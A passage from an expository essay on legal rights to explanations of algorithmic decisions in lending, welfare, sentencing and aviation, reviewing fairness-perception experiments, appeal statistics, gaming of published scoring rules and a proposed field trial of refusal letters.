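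Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, so affected people cannot sue under it. Until 2030, he must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation (a "cure period") before acting, unless it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the 2026–27 budget year, assuming the work would require an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee. Starting in January 2028, he must publish the number of cases he brings and cure periods he offers each year. That requirement expires at the beginning of 2030, so it will probably produce only two reports.

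### Weights for citizens and reports for everyone

French law requires much more when the operator is the state. Under rules that followed the Digital Republic Act of 2016, a person affected by an administrative decision based on an algorithm can ask how far the algorithm contributed, which data it used, where the data came from, and which parameters and weights it applied to her case. The office must answer in an intelligible form, except where the law protects a secret. A welfare recipient could use the answer to redo the calculation, as the Australian debt notices required.

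In 2018 the French Constitutional Council also ruled that a public body may not base an individual decision exclusively on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the control and approval of the people responsible for it. Those people must be able to explain to the affected person, in detail, how the system treated her. Vredenburgh declines to adopt this strict rule for every institution, but France has accepted it for one class of decisions. France probably gives up little by doing so, since most taxes and benefits follow rules that a legislature has already written. A bank would give up a good deal more.

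Aviation law requires a public explanation of a crash, even for people who were not the subject of any decision. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty on international civil aviation, the country where an aircraft crashes must investigate and publish a final report, within 12 months if possible, without anyone having to request it. The investigation is meant to prevent accidents, not to assign blame, so the report explains the design, the maintenance and the crew's actions but leaves responsibility to the courts. Indonesia published its report on the Lion Air crash in October 2019, just within 12 months. Ethiopia did not publish its final report on the Ethiopian Airlines crash until December 2022, and American and French investigators disputed parts of it.

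The families could read why one failed sensor could push the plane's nose down, which is a fuller causal explanation than any applicant gets from a bank. A bank with 10,000 refusals could not investigate each one this way, but a regulator could reasonably ask it to publish one report on a model that had wrongly refused thousands of applicants.

| Law | Who must explain | To whom | What | On request or automatic | Remedy |
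|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | Lender | Rejected applicant | Specific principal reasons | Automatic, or on request if the lender tells her she can ask | Private lawsuit; federal regulators |
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Operator, including a scoring company whose score is decisive | Person subject to a solely automated decision | Procedure and principles actually applied to her data | General information automatic; explanation on request | Human intervention, contestation, complaint to a regulator, lawsuit |
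| EU Consumer Credit Directive | Lender | Consumer whose assessment involved automated processing | Logic, risks and effect of the assessment | On request | Review by a person |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Operator of a listed high-risk system | Person significantly and adversely affected | System's role and main elements of the decision | On request | Complaint to a market surveillance authority |
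| EU Platform Work Directive | Work platform | Platform worker | Reasons for the decision, and a contact person | Explanation on request; written reasons automatic for suspension or refused pay | Review within two weeks; correction or compensation |
| Wisconsin's rule after Loomis | Author of the report to the court | Sentencing judge and defendant | Warnings about the score, but not its weights | Automatic | Appeal against the sentence |
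| Colorado Senate Bill 26-189 | Operator | Person refused or offered materially worse terms | Decision and system's role; then the system's identity and kinds of data used | Notice automatic; further details on request | Correction, and human review if commercially reasonable; no private lawsuit |
| French rules on administrative algorithms | Public body | Person affected by the decision | Data, parameters and weights applied to her case | Notice automatic; details on request | Complaint and administrative courts |
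| Chicago Convention, Annex 13 | Country conducting the investigation | Everyone | Causes of the accident | Automatic | None in the report itself; separate lawsuits |

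## What explanations do for the people who receive them

Lenders, benefits offices and work platforms must now write many letters giving reasons for their decisions, and these letters are worthwhile only if people can use them. Vredenburgh expects reasons to help people correct mistakes and plan, while Edwards and Veale expect few people to use them. Metikoš and van Domselaar worry that a kind but false reason will keep people quiet, and banks fear that applicants will use what they learn to game the system. Researchers can test these predictions about behaviour, but many of the experiments measure how fair a decision seems to people who read about it, because that is easier to measure.

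### Reading about somebody else's refusal

Schoeffer, Kuehl and Machowski (2022) told 397 people online that a finance company had refused someone a home loan. One group learned nothing more. A second group also learned that a computer had made the decision and saw the facts it had considered. A third also saw those facts ranked by importance, and a fourth saw all of this plus three changes that would each have reversed the decision. Participants then rated *informational fairness* (roughly, whether the applicant had received a proper explanation) on a scale from 1 to 5.

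The average rating was 2.71 with no explanation, 2.93 with the facts, 3.30 with the ranking and 3.68 with the possible changes as well. The fullest letter rated about 0.9 standard deviations higher than the barest, which is a large difference. But the facts alone made no reliable difference, and trust in the system rose by only about half a standard deviation.

The participants approved of a flawed system. It counted the applicant's gender and marital status, which American lenders may not hold against anyone. It ranked credit history as the most important factor, but the three suggested changes left it out because they covered only things that people can readily change. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that the participants' ratings do not measure whether the system is actually fair, and a bank that quoted such ratings to defend its lending would be misusing them.

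Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) asked in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* whether the style of an explanation matters. They wrote cases about loans, promotions, car insurance and frozen bank accounts, all ending badly for the person concerned. An explanation could list how much each fact weighed, state what would have changed the result, describe a similar past customer, or give statistics for people of the same age or sex.

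When 325 people each saw one style of explanation or none, the style hardly affected their ratings. In the loan cases, it accounted for about 3 percent of the variation in how fair the process seemed. When another 65 people compared all four styles for the same case, it accounted for about 8 percent, and explanations that cited a similar past customer were rated lowest. For instance, one driver paid more because a woman with a comparable record had later had an accident. Several of the 19 people interviewed objected to judging one person by what another had done.

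A refused applicant usually receives one letter, so the reactions of the 325 people are the better guide to how she would feel. Someone who applies to four lenders may react more like the 65.

In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) had 267 participants read about Kim, whose bank had refused her a loan for a holiday or a house. They separately varied whether Kim received an explanation, whether a person oversaw the computer, and whether she could contest the result. Explanations raised ratings of informational fairness, with a partial eta squared of 0.22 (the share, from 0 to 1, of otherwise unexplained variation that a factor accounts for). The right to contest raised ratings of the procedure (0.14). Human oversight had no detectable effect on either rating.

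Participants' overall judgments of fairness followed their view of the procedure much more closely than their view of the information. This fits the position that what people are owed is a way to contest decisions. But even participants who read that Kim could appeal tended to disagree that she had a voice. On a scale from −3 to 3, the average rating for voice was −1.84 without an appeal and −0.81 or −0.65 with one, depending on the kind of appeal.

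An earlier laboratory study by Lee, Jain and colleagues (2019), *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness*, had similar results. An algorithm divided goods among the members of a group. Explaining why each person got their share had mixed effects, and some people thought the division less fair once they could see how their share compared with other people's. Letting the group adjust the division consistently made it seem fairer.

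### Reasons with nothing in them

Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, tested whether a reason needs any content. Their study, published in a journal in 2026, was much larger than the earlier ones, with 4,250 participants who matched the German population in age, gender and education. They read official letters to an asylum seeker who wanted to live nearer his sister, a mother who wanted a bilingual daycare place, and a graduate applying for a master's course.

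Some letters gave only the decision. Some added a generic statement that the office had followed the applicable regulations. Others stated the general criteria, and the fullest letters also explained the individual case, either by its cause (the chosen daycare centres had no places) or by a counterfactual (a place would have been available at centres further away). The table shows how much each kind of letter added to a seven-point fairness rating, compared with a letter that gave no reason.

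| Content of the letter | Person decided | Computer decided |
|---|---|---|
| Empty reference to regulations | +0.39 | +0.30 |
| General criteria | +0.34 | +0.48 |
| Counterfactual for this case | +0.74 | +1.10 |
| Cause in this case | +0.82 | +1.22 |

When no reason was given, people rated the computer's decision 0.58 points below the same decision by a person. The empty sentence closed about half of that gap. Specific reasons raised ratings far more, and a computer's decision with a specific reason scored higher than a person's decision with none. This large study confirms the earlier finding that fuller explanations seem fairer, and shows that some of the benefit comes from the mere appearance of a reason. In the university case, when a person had signed the letter, the empty sentence pleased readers as much as a specific reason and more than the actual criteria.

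In 1978 Ellen Langer and colleagues found that an empty reason can persuade people almost as well as a real one when the request is small. They had a woman ask to jump the queue for a photocopier. When she had five pages to copy, 60 percent of people agreed if she gave no reason, 94 percent if she said she was in a rush, and 93 percent if she said she had to make copies. When she had twenty pages, saying she had to make copies worked no better than giving no reason. People apparently pay closer attention when a request is more inconvenient, so a real borrower may be more critical than a paid participant reading about Kim.

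A specific reason could still fool the mother. Suppose the daycare centre did have a place, but the office gave it to a councillor's niece. The letter to the mother would read exactly the same, and the participants would give it the same rating because they could judge only the letter. Whether the office treated her fairly depends on what happened to the place. Offices also sometimes apply a good rule correctly but explain it so badly that people feel cheated.

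Explanations also affect what people do. Jerald Greenberg reported in 1990 on a manufacturer that temporarily cut pay by 15 percent at two of its plants. Managers at one plant explained the cut fully and apologetically, while managers at the other said little. Employee theft rose at both plants, but by much more where managers had said little. In 2000, Allan Lind and colleagues published a study of 996 people who had recently lost their jobs. Whether these people filed a legal claim was most strongly related to how they felt their employer had treated them when they lost their jobs.

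That is good news if the pay cut was necessary and the dismissals were lawful. If they were not, the considerate employer has avoided claims it deserved. We can't tell from the interviews whether the claims that courtesy prevented were justified, and the interviews are about decisions made by humans, not AI.

How fair people think a model is does not always affect how they behave, either. *Understanding Decision Subjects' Engagement with and Perceived Fairness of AI Models* (2024) describes three experiments in which people dealt with an AI model repeatedly and could invest in improving their qualifications. People whose group the model treated worse thought it less fair, but they were no less willing to keep dealing with it or to invest in their qualifications.

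### A reviewer who barely looks

Later evidence casts doubt on the finding that human oversight made no difference to Kim's case. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments in which 7,651 participants judged decisions about sentencing, bail and arbitration. Participants thought an algorithm deciding alone was less fair than a human judge, but the difference disappeared when a judge consulted the algorithm and made the final decision.

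NJB's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap* compared thorough and brief reviews by a judge and found that brief ones were enough. A token reviewer can make a flawed system look legitimate, a danger Chen and colleagues call "human-washing". The effect was complete among White and conservative participants but only partial among Black liberals.

The two results may both be right, since a judge who sends someone to prison has a different role from a bank employee who checks loan files. But the loan study had only about 133 people on each side of the comparison, so it would probably have missed an effect much smaller than half a standard deviation. It may also matter who the reviewer is. In *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025), 223 people judged how a public authority enforced its rules. The decision-maker's profile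 affected how able and honest that person seemed, and through this how fair the process seemed. The type of model and the source of its data did not.

In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found in two experiments that a hearing and a more understandable decision can narrow the gap in perceived fairness between human and AI judges. People preferred human judges mainly because they expected them to be more accurate and thorough. An applicant who expects this of a reviewer with two minutes for her file is mistaken, and she may drop a complaint that would have succeeded. Explaining the system to the reviewer may not fix this, because explanations can also increase trust in bad advice, as Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues found among 200 online participants in *Unveiling the hidden layer*.

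### Who appeals, and who wins

American health insurance provides some of the best field data on how people respond to refusals, because insurers must give written reasons and report appeals. Many older Americans get their public health cover through private Medicare Advantage plans, which often require approval before treatment. According to KFF, a health policy research organisation, these plans fully or partly refused 3.2 million requests in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7 percent of the refusals, and the plans fully or partly reversed 81.7 percent of the refusals that were appealed.

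Out of 1,000 refusals, then, people appealed 117 and won about 96. If only one in nine of the other 883 refusals was wrong, more errors would have remained than appeals corrected. Patients with plans from the federal insurance marketplace appealed even less often, contesting fewer than 1 percent of refused claims in 2023, and their insurers upheld the original decision in 56 percent of those appeals.

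These figures support Edwards and Veale's view that few people will use a right they must exercise themselves. In the earlier worked example, 54 percent of wrongly refused applicants would have to appeal for the explainable system to match the opaque one, and these figures are far lower. The comparison is rough, since people with a good case probably appeal more often than people without one.

The same figures are a problem for the view that a reliable system makes challenges unnecessary, because the plans gave way in four out of five appeals. Some reversals must have happened because documents arrived late, not because the insurer made a mistake. Doctors also file many of the appeals, and they know which arguments will work, much like the free experts Vredenburgh wants. The figures can't show whether the written reasons helped, because every patient was entitled to them. Testing that would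 require a comparison with similar patients who could appeal but did not know why the plan had refused them.

### Corrected files and later loans

In the United States, someone refused credit by a lender that used a credit report can get a free copy of the report, dispute any errors and apply again. The Federal Trade Commission tested the review and dispute steps in a study it reported to Congress in 2012, in which trained helpers went through credit reports with 1,001 consumers. About 26 percent found at least one potentially important error, and 21 percent had a report changed after disputing it. The change altered the credit scores of 13 percent and moved about 5 percent to a better risk band, which could mean a cheaper loan.

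Borrowers in that 5 percent gain a lot from seeing their files, but the rest gain little from a correction. The study drew its participants from the general population, and errors may be more common among people whom a lender has just refused. Participants also had a helper, so the study shows how much correction is possible with good support, but not how many people get that far after an ordinary refusal letter.

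Information can also help people whose files are accurate. Tatiana Homonoff, Rourke O'Brien and Abigail Sussman ran a field experiment with more than 400,000 student loan borrowers, some of whom received regular emails reminding them that they could look up their credit score. Those borrowers made fewer late payments, and their scores ended up less than a point higher on average, partly because most of them did not look. The experiment was randomised and measured real behaviour over a long period, so it is stronger evidence than any rating of Kim's letter. It supports Vredenburgh's claim about planning only modestly, and the borrowers who looked learned their score, not the reasons for a refusal.

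### Gaming

An interviewee in a study by Binns and colleagues worried that explaining an algorithm "would incentivise people to work out how to game" it. Whether that is a problem depends on what people change. Lenders count a long credit history in an applicant's favour because people who have handled credit well for years tend to keep doing so. An applicant can build that history by paying her bills for years, or she can pay a company to have a stranger add her to an old, well-kept credit card account, which may then appear in her own file. Both routes change her credit history, which the lender uses as a *proxy* for her reliability as a borrower, but only paying her bills changes that reliability.

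Suppose 1,000 applicants have long credit histories and 50 of them default, or 5 percent. Another 200 appear to have long histories because they paid to share someone else's account, and 30 of those default. The lender now sees 80 defaults among 1,200 people, or 6.7 percent, and charges everyone with a long history a little more. In 2007 the company behind the FICO credit score announced that it would stop counting such shared accounts. The following year it decided to try to filter out only the purchased ones, because many married people legitimately share accounts.

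Moritz Hardt and colleagues studied the general problem in 2016 as a game in which an institution publishes a rule and people respond to it. Suppose a loan is worth 200 to an applicant and it costs her 10 to fake each point of her score. If the published pass mark is 60, everyone with a true score between 40 and 60 will find it worthwhile to fake the difference. A bank that expects this can raise the mark to 80. Only people whose true score is at least 60 will then find it worthwhile to reach the mark, so the bank again lends to exactly the people it wanted.

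But an honest applicant with a true score of 65 must now spend 150 to get a loan she already deserved. If faking costs her 20 a point, because she has less money or fewer contacts, she would have to spend 300, and she gives up. Two 2019 papers, one by Smitha Milli and colleagues and one by Lily Hu and colleagues, show that these burdens on qualified people can fall hardest on groups that are already worse off.

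Field evidence confirms that people respond to rules they know. Colombia used a points formula to decide which households were poor enough for welfare programmes. Adriana Camacho and Emily Conover found that a suspicious number of households began to score just inside the limit at about the time local officials learned the formula. The pattern was stronger where elections for mayor were close, which suggests that politicians were trading eligibility for votes. The danger came from the people who ran the system knowing the formula, so hiding it from poor families would not have helped.

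In Kenya, Daniel Björkegren and colleagues paid people according to how they used their phones and told some of them the rule. Among the disclosed rules, those that accounted for how easily people could change each habit worked better than ordinary ones. A bank can therefore rely less on secrecy if it gives less weight to signs that are easy to fake.

Vredenburgh answers that institutions should explain what causes good outcomes, as when the university learns what helps its students instead of which facilities a ranking counts. If a bank tells an applicant that people whose repayments exceed 40 percent of their income tend to fall behind, her obvious response is to reduce her repayments, which makes her a safer borrower. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan gave this idea some mathematical support in 2019. In their model, people can put effort into improving or into gaming the rule, and if any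 reasonable rule can encourage improvement, a simple weighted sum can too, so publishing a formula need not lead people to game it.

But the explanation must also be true. If the bank's score counts the age of an applicant's car, American law makes the bank cite the car, and advice about what really makes people repay would hide why she was refused. To follow Vredenburgh's advice honestly, the bank has to change its model as well as its letter, so that the model scores people on what causes repayment. John Miller, Milli and Hardt showed in 2020 that designing rules that reward real improvement amounts to working out what causes what. Lenders can do some of that. A parole board would find it much harder, though a prisoner can't game a factor like his age at first arrest. That difficulty makes London's argument for opaque but accurate tools stronger for parole than for lending.

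### An experiment with refusal letters

A story about Kim can show which letters people like, but not whether a letter helps someone correct an error in their file or apply again. Yurrita (2023), in *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making*, similarly criticizes most research for testing explanations separately from people's right to contest decisions. The insurance figures describe real challenges but have no comparison group. The study most relevant to the dispute would randomly assign different letters to people whom a lender has actually refused.

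American law would allow much of this experiment, because a lender may either state its reasons for refusing an applicant or tell her that she can ask for them. One group of refused applicants could be told only that they can ask for the reasons. A second could receive the usual principal reasons. A third could receive the figures in their own file, with changes that reversed the decision when the bank reran the model. Everyone would have the same right to a review by someone with the power to change the result, so any difference between the groups would come from the explanations.

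The researchers would count how many people ask for reasons, dispute an entry, win a review or later get a loan. If 2 percent of people who received the bare letter had their refusal reversed, compared with 3 percent of those who received the fullest letter, detecting the difference reliably would take about 3,800 people in each group. A large lender could find that many in weeks.

The lender should also spend a couple of years tracking repayment by everyone who later gets a loan. If applicants who received the fullest letters get more loans and repay them as well as other borrowers do, the letters helped them correct mistakes or become safer customers. If they get more loans but default more often, they learned to look safer without becoming safer, and the bank's fear of gaming was justified.
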